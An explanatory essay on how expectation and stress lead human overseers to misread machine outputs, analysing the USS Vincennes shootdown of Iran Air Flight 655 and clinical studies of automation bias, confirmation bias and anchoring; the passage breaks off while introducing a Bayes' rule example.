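# How expectation and stress lead people to misread machine outputs

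## How people who supervise machines can misread them

*Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655* recounts how the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner was on a routine flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The ship's computer showed it climbing, but in the last moments before the ship fired, the crew told the captain that it was descending.

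The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) suggested that stress may have played a major role, together with "scenario fulfillment", the investigators' term for unconsciously distorting data to fit a scenario already in mind. They concluded that Aegis, the radar and combat computer system on the Vincennes, had worked as designed. The same kind of error is a concern wherever a machine measures or recommends and a person makes the final decision, as when nurses watch a patient monitor or people check a language model's answers. An overseer is someone who reads a machine's output and can accept, question or override it. An expectation is what the overseer believes before reading the output, and a misreading is taking the output to show or support something it does not. An overseer who correctly reads a wrong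 output has not misread it, though the result may be just as bad.

### From sensor to decision

A sensor or model produces an output, and a display presents it. Someone sees it, works out what it means and tells others. The person who decides what to do is often someone else. Expectations can affect any of these stages, as the Vincennes's track of Flight 655 shows.

Expectation can affect what a machine reports, because people choose where to point its sensors and what to ask it. An operator on the USS Vincennes queried the aircraft with IFF (identification friend or foe, radio equipment that displays the code an aircraft returns) but left the range setting on the airfield, and so may have picked up another aircraft's code. Nobody knows whether expectation contributed to that mistake. It plainly affects the result when a doctor orders only the test for the disease she suspects, or when someone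 words a question to a language model around the answer he expects.

On the display, earlier conclusions sit next to measurements. Once an operator had tagged the track as an F-14 fighter on the ship's large screen, his judgment looked like one more piece of data. Perception comes next, and here people can miss a value or take it for another: several of the crew remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet when the system had it above 12,000. (They gave these figures afterwards, so some may have misremembered what they had correctly seen.)

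People have to interpret even a figure they have read correctly. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewing the inquiry, noted that the aircraft's mid-range altitude was consistent with either a hostile or a commercial flight. Anyone using the altitude to identify the aircraft therefore had to rely on what they believed about it. People then tend to report their conclusion without the reading behind it, and on the Vincennes everyone accepted the reports of one coordinator who had become convinced that the track was an F-14. An expectation of attack can also lower the amount of evidence a person requires before acting. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, calls this amount the criterion.

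Radiologists divide their mistakes along similar lines. In *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) distinguish system errors, such as poor image quality; visual-perceptual errors, in which the reader never notices the abnormality; and cognitive errors, in which the reader notices it but draws the wrong conclusion. Cognitive errors are the largest group, accounting for up to 74% of errors in some kinds of imaging. The distinction matters because a sharper screen may help a radiologist who overlooked a mass but will do little for one who saw it and called it benign.

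### What the expectation is about

Overseers hold expectations about the state of the world, what the machine will show, and whether the machine is working. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe all three in reviewers, the overseers who check an AI's answers or work. Reviewers usually have some idea of which answer is right when they come to a question. They may also guess the model's answer before they see it. And they may assume that the model is extremely competent, because they think no one would pay them to evaluate it otherwise.

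What a person believes about a situation can differ from what they expect a machine to show. A nurse may be sure that her patient is stable and still expect the alarm to sound each time he rolls over, because she knows that a sensor is loose. When an output surprises her, she has to revise one of her beliefs and conclude either that the patient has got worse or that the monitor is wrong.

Intensive care monitors often raise false alarms. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored the monitor data of 461 patients and annotated 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms. According to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, a later account by one of the team, the study's 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms of all kinds in a month. Among the six annotated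 types, the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 68.7% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that needs immediate treatment, to 3.3% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow one. A nurse who expects a ventricular bradycardia alarm to be false will be right about 29 times in 30, but this reasonable expectation may lead her to ignore a real one.

Wording alone can change what people believe about a machine. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells with an AI's advice. The experimenters told one group that the AI was 20% wrong, told another that it was 80% correct, and gave a third no figure. On the samples where the AI misled people, their mean error rates were 13%, 20% and 29% respectively. The warning did not seem to hurt performance where the AI was right, but participants made so few mistakes on most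 of those samples that it had little chance to do so.

### Four biases at one bedside

Suppose a patient is bleeding internally after abdominal surgery. His heart is speeding up, his blood pressure is falling, and a nurse is reading his monitor.

*Confirmation bias* means seeking, interpreting or weighting evidence in favour of what one already believes, more than the evidence warrants. *What's the Difference?* (2026), drawing on a review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, describes it as pervasive and largely unintentional. The nurse believes that the patient is in pain, so she takes his fast heart rate as a sign of pain and attributes the low blood pressure reading to a loose cuff without checking it.

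*Automation bias* is following a machine's output, or failing to act because it gave no prompt, instead of checking other available evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* reproduces an early definition that describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Suppose a nurse has no theory about a patient who is pale and sweating. Someone has set the alarm limits too wide, so the monitor stays silent and she moves on to the next bed, which is an omission error. If the monitor had signalled a cardiac arrest and she had started chest compressions on a man who was talking to her, she would have made a commission error.

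Omission errors can be serious enough that people do worse with a faulty aid than with none. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants whose software failed to raise an alert missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants with no such software. Newer tools have not removed the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its size seems to vary with task, interface and accountability.

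*Anchoring* is giving too much weight to the first figure or answer seen. A nurse reads a patient's upper blood pressure as 130 on arrival, then 92, then 90. When the surgeon rings to ask how the patient is doing, she answers "about 110". The first reading has pulled her estimate up, though she has formed no view of the cause and has not relied on the monitor in place of her own judgement.

When a person's judgment is a number, researchers can measure this pull. Let *I* be the person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final judgment. The weight of advice is then

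(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

which is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if the person adopts it outright. A pathologist who first puts the share of tumour cells at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts make such estimates on 20 image patches, alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. Using a related statistical model, they found that the AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first figure did, and they read this as moderate anchoring. It need not be a fault. They also note that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, and that people on average move only about 30% of the way. The harm is clearer in another of their results: experts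 gave up a correct first estimate for wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%.

*Fixation error* is failure to revise an assessment of a situation as contrary evidence arrives. When the patient's pulse is slightly fast and his blood pressure is normal, the nurse reasonably decides that he is in pain. Over the next hour his pressure drops three times, and each time she gives him more painkiller. This is a fixation error because she keeps her first assessment despite several chances to reconsider it. Confirmation bias is one possible cause, but she may also be too busy to look properly, or may never have considered internal bleeding.

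One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine changing a single thing. If the monitor had shown something different, a nurse with automation bias would have acted differently, while a nurse with confirmation bias might well have explained that away too. An anchored estimate would change if the blood pressure readings were shown in another order. A colleague who had not been there for the previous hour might break a fixation. Real cases are harder to classify, and researchers do not always agree on what to call them. Conti and colleagues describe a radiologist who drops her own worry about a lesion because an AI has given it a low malignancy score, and they call this anchoring. It could equally be called automation bias, and Rosbach and colleagues say that researchers treat anchoring on a machine's advice as a facet of automation bias.

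### When the person and the machine disagree

An overseer who forms an opinion before she sees a machine's output can be drawn towards the machine's answer by automation bias or towards her own by confirmation bias. The harm each bias can do depends on which answer was right. Rosenbacke (2025) classifies clinicians' errors with AI on this basis. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, applied the scheme to data from 109 physicians, who judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The physicians diagnosed the lesions first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI whose diagnoses came with explanations. The table gives the counts from Wies and colleagues and the bias that can do harm in each case.

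| | Machine output right | Machine output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human's first opinion right** | Both are right, and neither bias pulls towards a wrong answer. Physicians still switched to a wrong diagnosis in 58 of 853 cases. | They disagree. Automation bias does the harm. Physicians gave up the right diagnosis in 64 of 146 cases. |
| **Human's first opinion wrong** | They disagree. Confirmation bias does the harm. Physicians kept the wrong diagnosis in 160 of 359 cases. | **False confirmation.** They share a mistake, and both biases favour it. Physicians kept the wrong diagnosis in 131 of 150 cases. |

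False confirmation is a wrong human judgment reinforced by a machine output that is wrong in the same way. When there are only two possible diagnoses, a physician and a machine that are both wrong always agree, which is not necessarily true when answers are percentages or free text. The figure of 131 should be interpreted with caution, since many of these physicians might have kept their diagnosis without AI. The machine's effect may be to increase their confidence. *What's the Difference?* cites experiments in which advice close to a person's first estimate made the person more confident but hardly changed the estimate. The weight of advice cannot measure this effect, because its formula divides by zero when the advice equals the initial estimate.

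*AI and XAI second opinion* describes a dispute among medical ethicists over how much reassurance to take from agreement between a doctor and an AI. Kempt and Nagel would let an AI supply the second opinion and call in another person only if it diverges significantly from the first physician's, while Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether the AI agrees or not. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, nobody else checks the cases in which the AI agrees with a physician's wrong diagnosis. In the melanoma data, the physician and the AI agreed 1,003 times and were both wrong in 150 of those cases, or 15%. The AI alone was wrong in about 20% of cases, so agreement gave some reassurance, but not much for a possible cancer.

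When the physicians disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 55% of cases where it was right and 44% where it was wrong. They had only a limited ability to tell good advice from bad. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* likewise found that clinicians often could not reliably distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

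Trusting the machine too much is a common explanation for such failures, but it fits only a minority of them here. The physicians ended with 413 wrong diagnoses. In 64 of these, they had abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and in 160 they had kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. Part of the difference arose because the AI was right four times in five, which gave physicians far more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The rates of the two errors were almost equal, at 44% and 45%. Not every rejection of good advice shows confirmation bias, since a physician can have good reasons to trust her own judgment and still be wrong. The counts include only the physicians' decisions, not their reasons.

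In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, short fictional cases with AI recommendations. The clinicians accepted 50% of the incorrect recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones, so over-reliance was the larger problem. Because they did not record their own diagnosis first, we cannot tell how often they were protecting a prior opinion. In another study, by contrast, teachers were reluctant to follow an AI that contradicted what they believed about their students. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) cite that study in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* as a sign that automation bias may not be the main way in which experts deal with AI.

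Advice to trust machines less would therefore help some overseers and harm others. It might have stopped physicians from abandoning some of the 64 correct diagnoses they changed after bad advice, but it might also have stopped them from correcting some of the 199 wrong diagnoses they fixed after good advice. It would have been poor advice for the crew of the Vincennes, because the US Department of Defense investigators thought the captain might not have fired if the ship's computer had been his only source of information.

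## The USS Vincennes and the term "scenario fulfillment"

Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, was directing a gun battle against small boats and relied on his crew to tell him Flight 655's altitude over an internal voice circuit, rather than reading it from a screen himself. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Department of Defense inquiry, could compare the testimony of the people who had been watching the consoles with magnetic tapes that held the ship's radar and command data second by second. The testimony and the tapes disagreed about whether the aircraft was climbing, and the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as the explanation.

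### What the crew expected

The Vincennes joined the US force in the Persian Gulf in May 1988, late in the war between Iran and Iraq. Both countries were attacking merchant ships, and the US Navy was escorting tankers. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake. In April 1988, American and Iranian forces had fought in the Gulf. Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas during the fighting, and the USS Wainwright fired on one that kept approaching despite warnings.

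In late June the task force told its ships that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both military and civilian aircraft. It also warned of Iranian attacks around the holiday weekend of 4 July. F-14s had flown a patrol from the airfield on each of the eight days before the shootdown. On the last two of those days the patrol started at about 10:30 local time, and on the day of the shootdown Flight 655 took off at 10:17.

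The crew also had reasons to expect an airliner. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week that July. But US ships were more used to challenging Iranian military aircraft. Of the 150 radio challenges they issued in the month before, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to commercial ones. Crews chose which aircraft to challenge, so these figures are a poor guide to what was in the air.

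A standing order required ships to identify every track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator gave Flight 655 this first label as it left the coast. (Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, calls it "unidentified assumed hostile" in his endorsement of the report.) At this point, the expectation of an enemy came from the rules as much as from the crew's own thinking. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, to whom Fogarty reported, later promised to have the order corrected.

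The surface fight had begun before the airliner took off. At 9:45 Iranian boats fired on the ship's helicopter, and at 10:13 the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on two groups of boats. At 10:20 a round jammed in one of the Vincennes's guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots so that the other gun could aim at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information center, where the crew watched the consoles.

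### Seven minutes

The ship's radar picked up the airliner at 10:17, 47 nautical miles away and 900 feet up. The computer gave it a four-digit track number. To see its course, speed, range and altitude, crew members had to "hook" the track by selecting its symbol on the console, then read the figures on a small panel called the character read-out. The four large screens at the front of the room showed each track's position and movement across the map, but they could not show altitude as it changed.

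The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule at his console, but Flight 655 was 27 minutes late. He also had the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which works in several modes. Civilian and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, while Mode II is for military aircraft. The airliner replied in Mode III throughout, with the code 6760. Around 10:20 the supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14.

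The reply had appeared on a separate device, the remote control indicator, which displays IFF replies from a distance set by the range gate. When an operator hooks a moving aircraft, the hook symbol travels with it, but on this equipment the range gate stayed where it was until someone moved it. The supervisor had hooked the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds. By then the symbol was well out over the water, but the gate was still near the airfield, where military aircraft were parked.

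A ship would not normally pick up a transmitter on the ground that far away, but that morning a layer of air near the surface was trapping radio waves and carrying them much farther than usual, an effect called ducting. The investigators concluded that a C-130 transport, an F-4 or an F-14 at the airfield could have sent the code, though they could not say which one did. The supervisor had probably read a real code correctly and attached it to the wrong aircraft. The ship's main system, which ties each reply to a track, never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

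Several of the crew believed they had also heard a report of an F-14 from the ship's signals intelligence room. The room's staff denied making one. Fogarty thought they probably had made one, while Crist traced the identification to the supervisor.

The crew soon began using the label in its warnings to the aircraft. At 10:19 it had addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" on the military distress frequency, which commercial aircraft were not expected to answer. By 10:21 this had become an "Iranian fighter", and by 10:22 an "Iranian F-14". Warnings on the international frequency still said "unknown aircraft", but the investigators thought that the airliner's pilot, who was climbing and talking to two control centres, was probably not listening to that frequency. The crew took his silence as another sign that the aircraft was attacking.

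At about 10:21, however, one officer saw that the track was slowly rising, jumped up and told Captain Rogers that it was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

By then Rogers had told the task force commander that he meant to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. Rogers held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. At around 15 miles the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data around the ship, began to report that it was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. He had first learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire. Two missiles reached the airliner at 10:24:43, at 13,500 feet.

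The ship recorded its radio warnings, some of which gave the aircraft's altitude. The table compares those altitudes with the computer's figures and with the altitudes crew members later said they had seen.

| Local time and range | Altitude in the ship's computer | Altitude in the recorded warnings | Altitudes the crew later recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:19, 40 miles | 4,000 ft | 4,000 ft | none |
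| 10:21, about 30 miles | 7,000 ft | 7,000 ft | 8,000 to 9,000 ft |
| 10:22, 20 miles | 10,000 ft | 10,000 ft | 9,000 to 10,500 ft |
| 10:23, 15 miles | 11,000 ft | none | 7,700 to 11,000 ft |
| 10:24, 10 miles | 12,950 ft | none | 7,800 to 10,000 ft |

The people giving the warnings still had the right altitude at 10:22. A warning at 10:24 gave the correct speed, 385 knots, although two crew members later remembered 445 and 450. Correct figures were available in the room until the end, and at least some of the crew were using them.

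The evidence for the false reports is weaker. The coordinator spoke on an internal circuit that is not among those the inquiry lists as recorded. Several people heard him, and Crist mentions a report that he was yelling by the end, so there is little doubt that he said something of the kind. But what we know of his exact words and their timing depends on witnesses' memories, and the formal hearings began ten days after the event.

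Some of the altitudes the crew remembered may date from after the missiles hit. The investigators concluded that one supervisor's figure of 7,800 feet was the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the impact. Three other men gave the same figure for moments before the impact, and one of them said he had not been able to get it out of his mind. A message sent from the ship on the evening of the shootdown included the figure 7,800 feet, and the men may have picked up the number from the message or from one another.

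### What the inquiry said about the mind

Fogarty could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, so he asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They arrived in Bahrain after the hearings had closed on 19 July, and he signed his report on 28 July. Opinion A.12, which draws on their advice, is only a few sentences long.

The opinion first suggests that stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". It then states as fact that the coordinator and the identification supervisor became convinced that the track was an F-14 after the Mode II report. From then on, the coordinator "appears to have distorted data flow", which the opinion describes as "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario", adding "scenario fulfillment" in brackets. It also says that the coordinator saw the officer in charge of air warfare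 as weak and inexperienced and took on a leading role himself, and that the coordinator's reports "could have influenced" the decision to fire.

In this opinion, Fogarty applied the term only to the coordinator, not to the captain or the crew as a whole. The term also excludes lying, since the distortion is unconscious. It is less clear what the coordinator is supposed to have distorted, because "data flow" could mean the figures as he saw them or as he passed them on. Crist's endorsement suggests the first, since he quotes an expert's view that "the mind may reject incongruent data" and so misperceive what is there. But the expert says only that the concept could apply to this case.

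### Testing the explanation

The evidence for the claims behind this explanation is uneven. There is good evidence that the coordinator believed the aircraft was an F-14, because he reported it as one over a recorded circuit at 10:20 and again a minute later. There is also good evidence that the ship's computer tracked the aircraft as climbing. An official of the Aegis programme said the data were as good as any his analysts had worked with, and the crew of a second frigate, USS Sides, also saw it climb. But the tapes don't show where the coordinator was looking, and the consoles used by the captain and his senior advisers left no record.

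No direct evidence links the belief to the false report. Crist reasoned that the coordinator could not have been reading his display, which would have shown the exact opposite, and that distortion under fatigue and stress was the most reasonable explanation left. Fogarty's report contains another explanation that Crist does not discuss, which weakens his argument by elimination.

Nobody measured the crew's stress, and the inquiry inferred it from the gunfire, the violent turn and the shortage of time. One recorded episode does look like strain. The officer in charge of air warfare kept pressing the wrong buttons when the system prompted him to select a weapon, while another operator asked more than twenty times for a guidance radar that the officer had not yet authorised. But the officer was also the only member of the air warfare team whom the inquiry considered inexperienced, and unfamiliarity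 with the console could have caused the same mistakes.

The timing is also hard to explain by scenario fulfillment. The coordinator took the aircraft for an F-14 from about 10:20, but according to the inquiry, the range and altitude that reached the captain over the internal circuit were correct until about 10:23:45. If believing the aircraft was an F-14 was enough to make the crew misread a climb as a descent, it is odd that they reported the climb correctly for more than three minutes. A defender could reply that altitude mattered little to what the crew expected at 30 miles, but that by 15 miles they would expect an attacker to be diving. That may be right, but it can't be tested with the evidence from 1988.

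The number of witnesses doesn't settle the matter either. Crowe, who called the altitude error the most puzzling of all, noted that three other watchstanders supported the coordinator. If four people had independently misread a rising number as a falling one, that would suggest a more systematic cause than a slip, perhaps a shared expectation or a fault in what they were seeing. But Crowe doubted that they had been independent. If the other three heard the coordinator and then remembered what they heard, the four accounts are little better evidence than one.

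#### Range taken for altitude

Fogarty's report includes an alternative explanation. He thought it "entirely possible" that the coordinator had called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes, or that the coordinator had misread his panel and swapped range and altitude.

The figures make it plausible that range was mistaken for altitude. In the last minute, the aircraft's range in miles and its altitude in thousands of feet were almost the same number. At 12 miles, it was at 12,370 feet. A range countdown of "twelve, eleven, ten" would have sounded like a descent from 12,000 feet to 10,000. Crist gives the reported rate of descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly what reading miles as thousands of feet would produce. The coordinator remembered no change in altitude between 15 and 11 miles, and then 10,000 feet at 10 miles.

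Under this explanation, a noisy circuit and two similar numbers were enough to cause the error, without anyone distorting evidence to fit a belief. Expectation could still have played a part, since people waiting for a dive had less reason to question a report of one. But this is a weaker claim than the inquiry's, because it concerns only what listeners failed to check and leaves open whether the coordinator misperceived anything.

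#### A display and a team that let the error through

A console showed altitude only as a number, so an operator had to remember the previous figure to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Nobody could check the altitude on the large screens. Crowe recommended that the Navy change this. The display made mistakes easier to make and harder to catch, but it does not by itself explain the report of a descent, because the altitude it showed was correct.

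Before reaching the Gulf, Rogers had reorganised the watch, moving responsibility for the air picture from the usual air warfare post to a senior officer who sat beside him. That officer also had to talk to the task force by radio, and the inquiry judged that this impaired his ability to assess the track for himself. The usual post went to the inexperienced officer, who became largely a console operator. Crist thought the change had removed a double check. The senior officer had the correct altitude available on the console in front of him but passed on the false one. He said he had "no reason to doubt" the men who reported it.

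#### The reused track number

Rogers offered another explanation, that the report of a descent was accurate but described a different aircraft. Dotterway (1992) presents this explanation, based on interviews with him, in her Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*.

American and allied ships shared their tracks over a data link, and each ship had its own block of track numbers. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474. The Sides had also detected it and entered it as 4131. The Aegis computer matched the two tracks to the same aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse without alerting the operators. The destroyer USS Spruance then happened to give 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, and the British ship HMS Manchester passed that track into the link the Vincennes was using.

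As Rogers told it, when the airliner was about 20 miles away, he asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number instead of hooking the symbol on the screen and so called up the A-6, which was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

Rogers's account depends on two aircraft having carried the number 4474 one after the other, and the inquiry's own log shows that they did. The inquiry had rejected a "track crossover" because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at the same time, but that does not rule out Rogers's account. The log also records that at 10:22 one operator on the Vincennes hooked track 4474 for five seconds, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. This would explain why two of the crew remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, which were far too high for the airliner. It might even have made the airliner appear to descend,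 since anyone who saw 11,900 feet and then looked back at the airliner, at about 10,000 feet, could have concluded that it had dropped.

Dotterway's own test is weaker evidence for two aircraft than she claims. She plotted 18 altitudes that witnesses recalled, separated those within 2,000 feet of the altitudes on the tapes from those further off, and found one group rising and the other falling. But removing the accurate memories will tend to leave a group that looks like a separate flight, whatever caused the errors. Scenario fulfillment, confusion between range and altitude, and memories of a falling wreck could each have produced her second group.

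The log also poses a problem for Rogers's account. It records track 4474 leaving the ship's system 40 seconds after the operator hooked it, by about 10:23:45 at the latest, and the coordinator began reporting a descent around then or later. The A-6 could have started a rumour of a diving aircraft at about 20 miles, where some of the crew did remember a descent, but the coordinator cannot have been reading its data as he called out the last few miles. Perhaps the idea came from the A-6 and the falling ranges seemed to confirm it. Nobody has shown that this happened, though every step is consistent with the recorded data.

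Sources differ on how certain the theory is. Roberts and Dotterway (1995), in *The Vincennes Incident*, call the mix-up "one possible explanation", while the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* states it as fact. Some caution about later retellings seems wise. Reuben Pitts, who had led the analysis of the Aegis data for the inquiry, gave a talk on the shootdown, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's notice for the talk (2009) described much of what people had written about the shootdown as incorrect.

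Rogers had an obvious interest in an explanation that began with a computer, but the investigators had a stake in the explanation too. They had to decide whether anyone was to blame, and an unconscious error brought on by combat is easier to forgive than carelessness. Fogarty found no negligence. Crist censured one officer administratively, but the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

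#### Critics of the psychological account

Dotterway's broader argument holds up even though her plots are weak. She argues that stress mattered less than the inquiry had supposed, and that the ship lacked negative feedback, a routine in which an error produces a signal that corrects it. On the Vincennes, the tapes could have shown within seconds that the report of a descent was wrong, but no one was assigned to compare what people were saying with the computer's data. The political scientist Gene Rochlin, in *Trapped in the Net* (1997), also looks at the organisation and the technology it depended on. The psychologist Gary Klein, in *Sources of Power* (1998), focuses more on how capable people build a story from the information they receive than on a bias that makes them reject it.

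These critics are right that an account of one petty officer's mind leaves out too much, including why a range gate could stay behind and why a computer could reassign a number without alerting anyone. But expectation can still play a part in their accounts. The code 1100 meant "F-14" only to people whom intelligence officers had told to look for F-14s, and the captain's adviser admitted that the warnings about the holiday weekend had influenced his judgment. The strongest evidence is therefore that expectation affected how the crew identified the aircraft. There is much weaker evidence that it led the coordinator to get an altitude wrong, which is what the inquiry coined the term "scenario fulfillment" to explain.

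### Whether the errors decided the outcome

Crowe thought that the ship would probably have fired anyway. He argued that without the F-14 report, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way, because an attacker might send a civilian code or none at all. He did not think that the correct altitude would have settled the matter either, because even at 13,000 feet and nine miles the aircraft was low enough to attack. In Crowe's view, the captain decided to fire because an aircraft from a partly military airfield was flying straight at a ship in combat and ignoring its warnings, and there were less than five minutes to decide what it was.

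Crist disagreed about the altitude, writing that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty had listed altitude among the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, so a false report of it is hard to dismiss as a detail.

The sequence of events gives Crowe some support. He puts the first report of a descent 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, when Rogers had already told his superior that he meant to engage. The coordinator's testimony would put it later still, since he recalled calling out a falling altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9. On the tapes the aircraft was at 12 miles at 10:24:00 and at 10 miles at 10:24:19, so it passed 11 miles a few seconds after Rogers turned the key. If the coordinator remembered the distances correctly, his reports cannot have influenced the decision. But he may well have misremembered the distances,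 as others misremembered the altitude.

Crowe's argument also depends on the standing order. The mistake about the F-14 made little difference only because the crew was already under orders to assume the aircraft was hostile. Someone less sure of that assumption might have given more weight to the aircraft's steady climb, civilian code and position inside a commercial air route.

At 10:21 a watchstander on the frigate Sides read the aircraft's altitude as 7,000 feet, saw a Mode III code and judged it to be a regular Iranian passenger flight. He and a colleague recalled telling the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember hearing it. The frigate's captain, David Carlson, also decided he need not worry about the aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command says he took it for an airliner and kept quiet because he assumed the Aegis radar gave the Vincennes a better picture than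 his own. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* says he thought it had not behaved like a combat aircraft.

The inquiry's log records only that he judged the aircraft a "non-threat". His reasons included its course, which would take it past his ship, and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. The second reason would make an F-14 less threatening, but it isn't evidence that the aircraft was an airliner. Later accounts may have made his judgment sound clearer than it was at the time.

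The Sides is the closest comparison in this case, though a rough one. Its crew had much the same data but judged the situation more accurately, so the data alone did not make it inevitable that a crew would see an attack. But the Sides was not fighting off boats, the aircraft was not heading toward it, and different people were on watch. Any of these could explain why its crew judged better.

Hindsight makes the Vincennes crew's expectation look worse than it may have been. If the aircraft had been an F-14, investigators might have praised the crew's readiness to see one, and would have had little reason to search the tapes for misread altitudes. Nobody has counted how often crews in the Gulf expected an attack and still read their displays correctly. The shootdown therefore proves that people can report the opposite of what their instruments show, but the rate and cause of such errors can't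 be determined from it. To find those, researchers would have to test many crews on the same display and vary what they expect or how much strain they are under. Fogarty recommended that the Navy study stress on ships with systems as complex as Aegis, because it appeared that combat stress "may have played a significant role".

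## Confirmation bias, and how to tell it from a reasonable expectation

An overseer who expects an attack and is slow to believe a reassuring display may be making a mistake, or she may be using what she knows, as a nurse does when she expects a loose sensor to raise another false alarm. Measuring misreading therefore requires a standard for how much an expectation should influence a person's judgment, and a way to detect when it has influenced them more than that.

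### Search, interpretation and weighting

Confirmation bias can affect which evidence people look for, how they interpret it and how much weight they give it. The psychologist Peter Wason published the classic experiment on biased search in 1960. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. He told them whether each set fitted the rule. Students who suspected "numbers that go up by two" tended to propose sets like 1, 3, 5. The rule was any three numbers in ascending order, so these sets all fitted and seemed to support the wrong idea. Only six students got the rule right at their first attempt.

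*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) traces the concept to this task, but also repeats Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha's objection that trying cases that ought to fit is sometimes the only way to find out that an idea is wrong. Had Wason's rule been "even numbers that go up by two", the student who tried 1, 3, 5 would have learnt of her mistake at once. A doctor who orders the test for the disease she suspects does the same, and a negative result can correct her. Her search is biased if she orders only tests that would come out the same whether or not she was right.

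The usual source for biased interpretation is a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They gave 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against, two invented studies, one with evidence that the penalty deters murder and one with evidence that it does not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. For half the students, the experimenters switched which method went with which result. Students tended to find the study that supported their own side more convincing and better conducted, whichever method it used. After reading both studies, each side said its view had grown stronger, though the experimenters relied on the students' own reports of this change.

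Raymond Nickerson's 1998 review, *Confirmation Bias: A Ubiquitous Phenomenon in Many Guises*, is the standard source on biased weighting. It collects studies in which people gave too much weight to evidence for a belief and too little to evidence against it. Weighting and interpretation overlap, since a student who calls a study badly designed is both interpreting it and giving it less weight. They are easier to separate on a display, where an operator who mistakes a climb for a descent has misread it, while one who sees the climb but dismisses it has read the display correctly and given it too little weight.

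### How much an expectation should count

Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability when evidence arrives, says how much weight is correct. Its odds form is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

An idea with probability *p* has odds of *p* / (1 − *p*). The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the idea is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the idea is false.

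In an invented case, an operator thinks that a contact on her screen is either an attacker or an airliner, and she puts the probability of an attacker at 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. The display then shows the contact climbing, which is five times as likely if it is an airliner. The likelihood ratio is 1/5, so the odds of an attacker fall to 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 and the probability to 0.8 / 1.8, or 0.44. She should now think an airliner slightly more likely. The table compares her with three other operators who see the same display.

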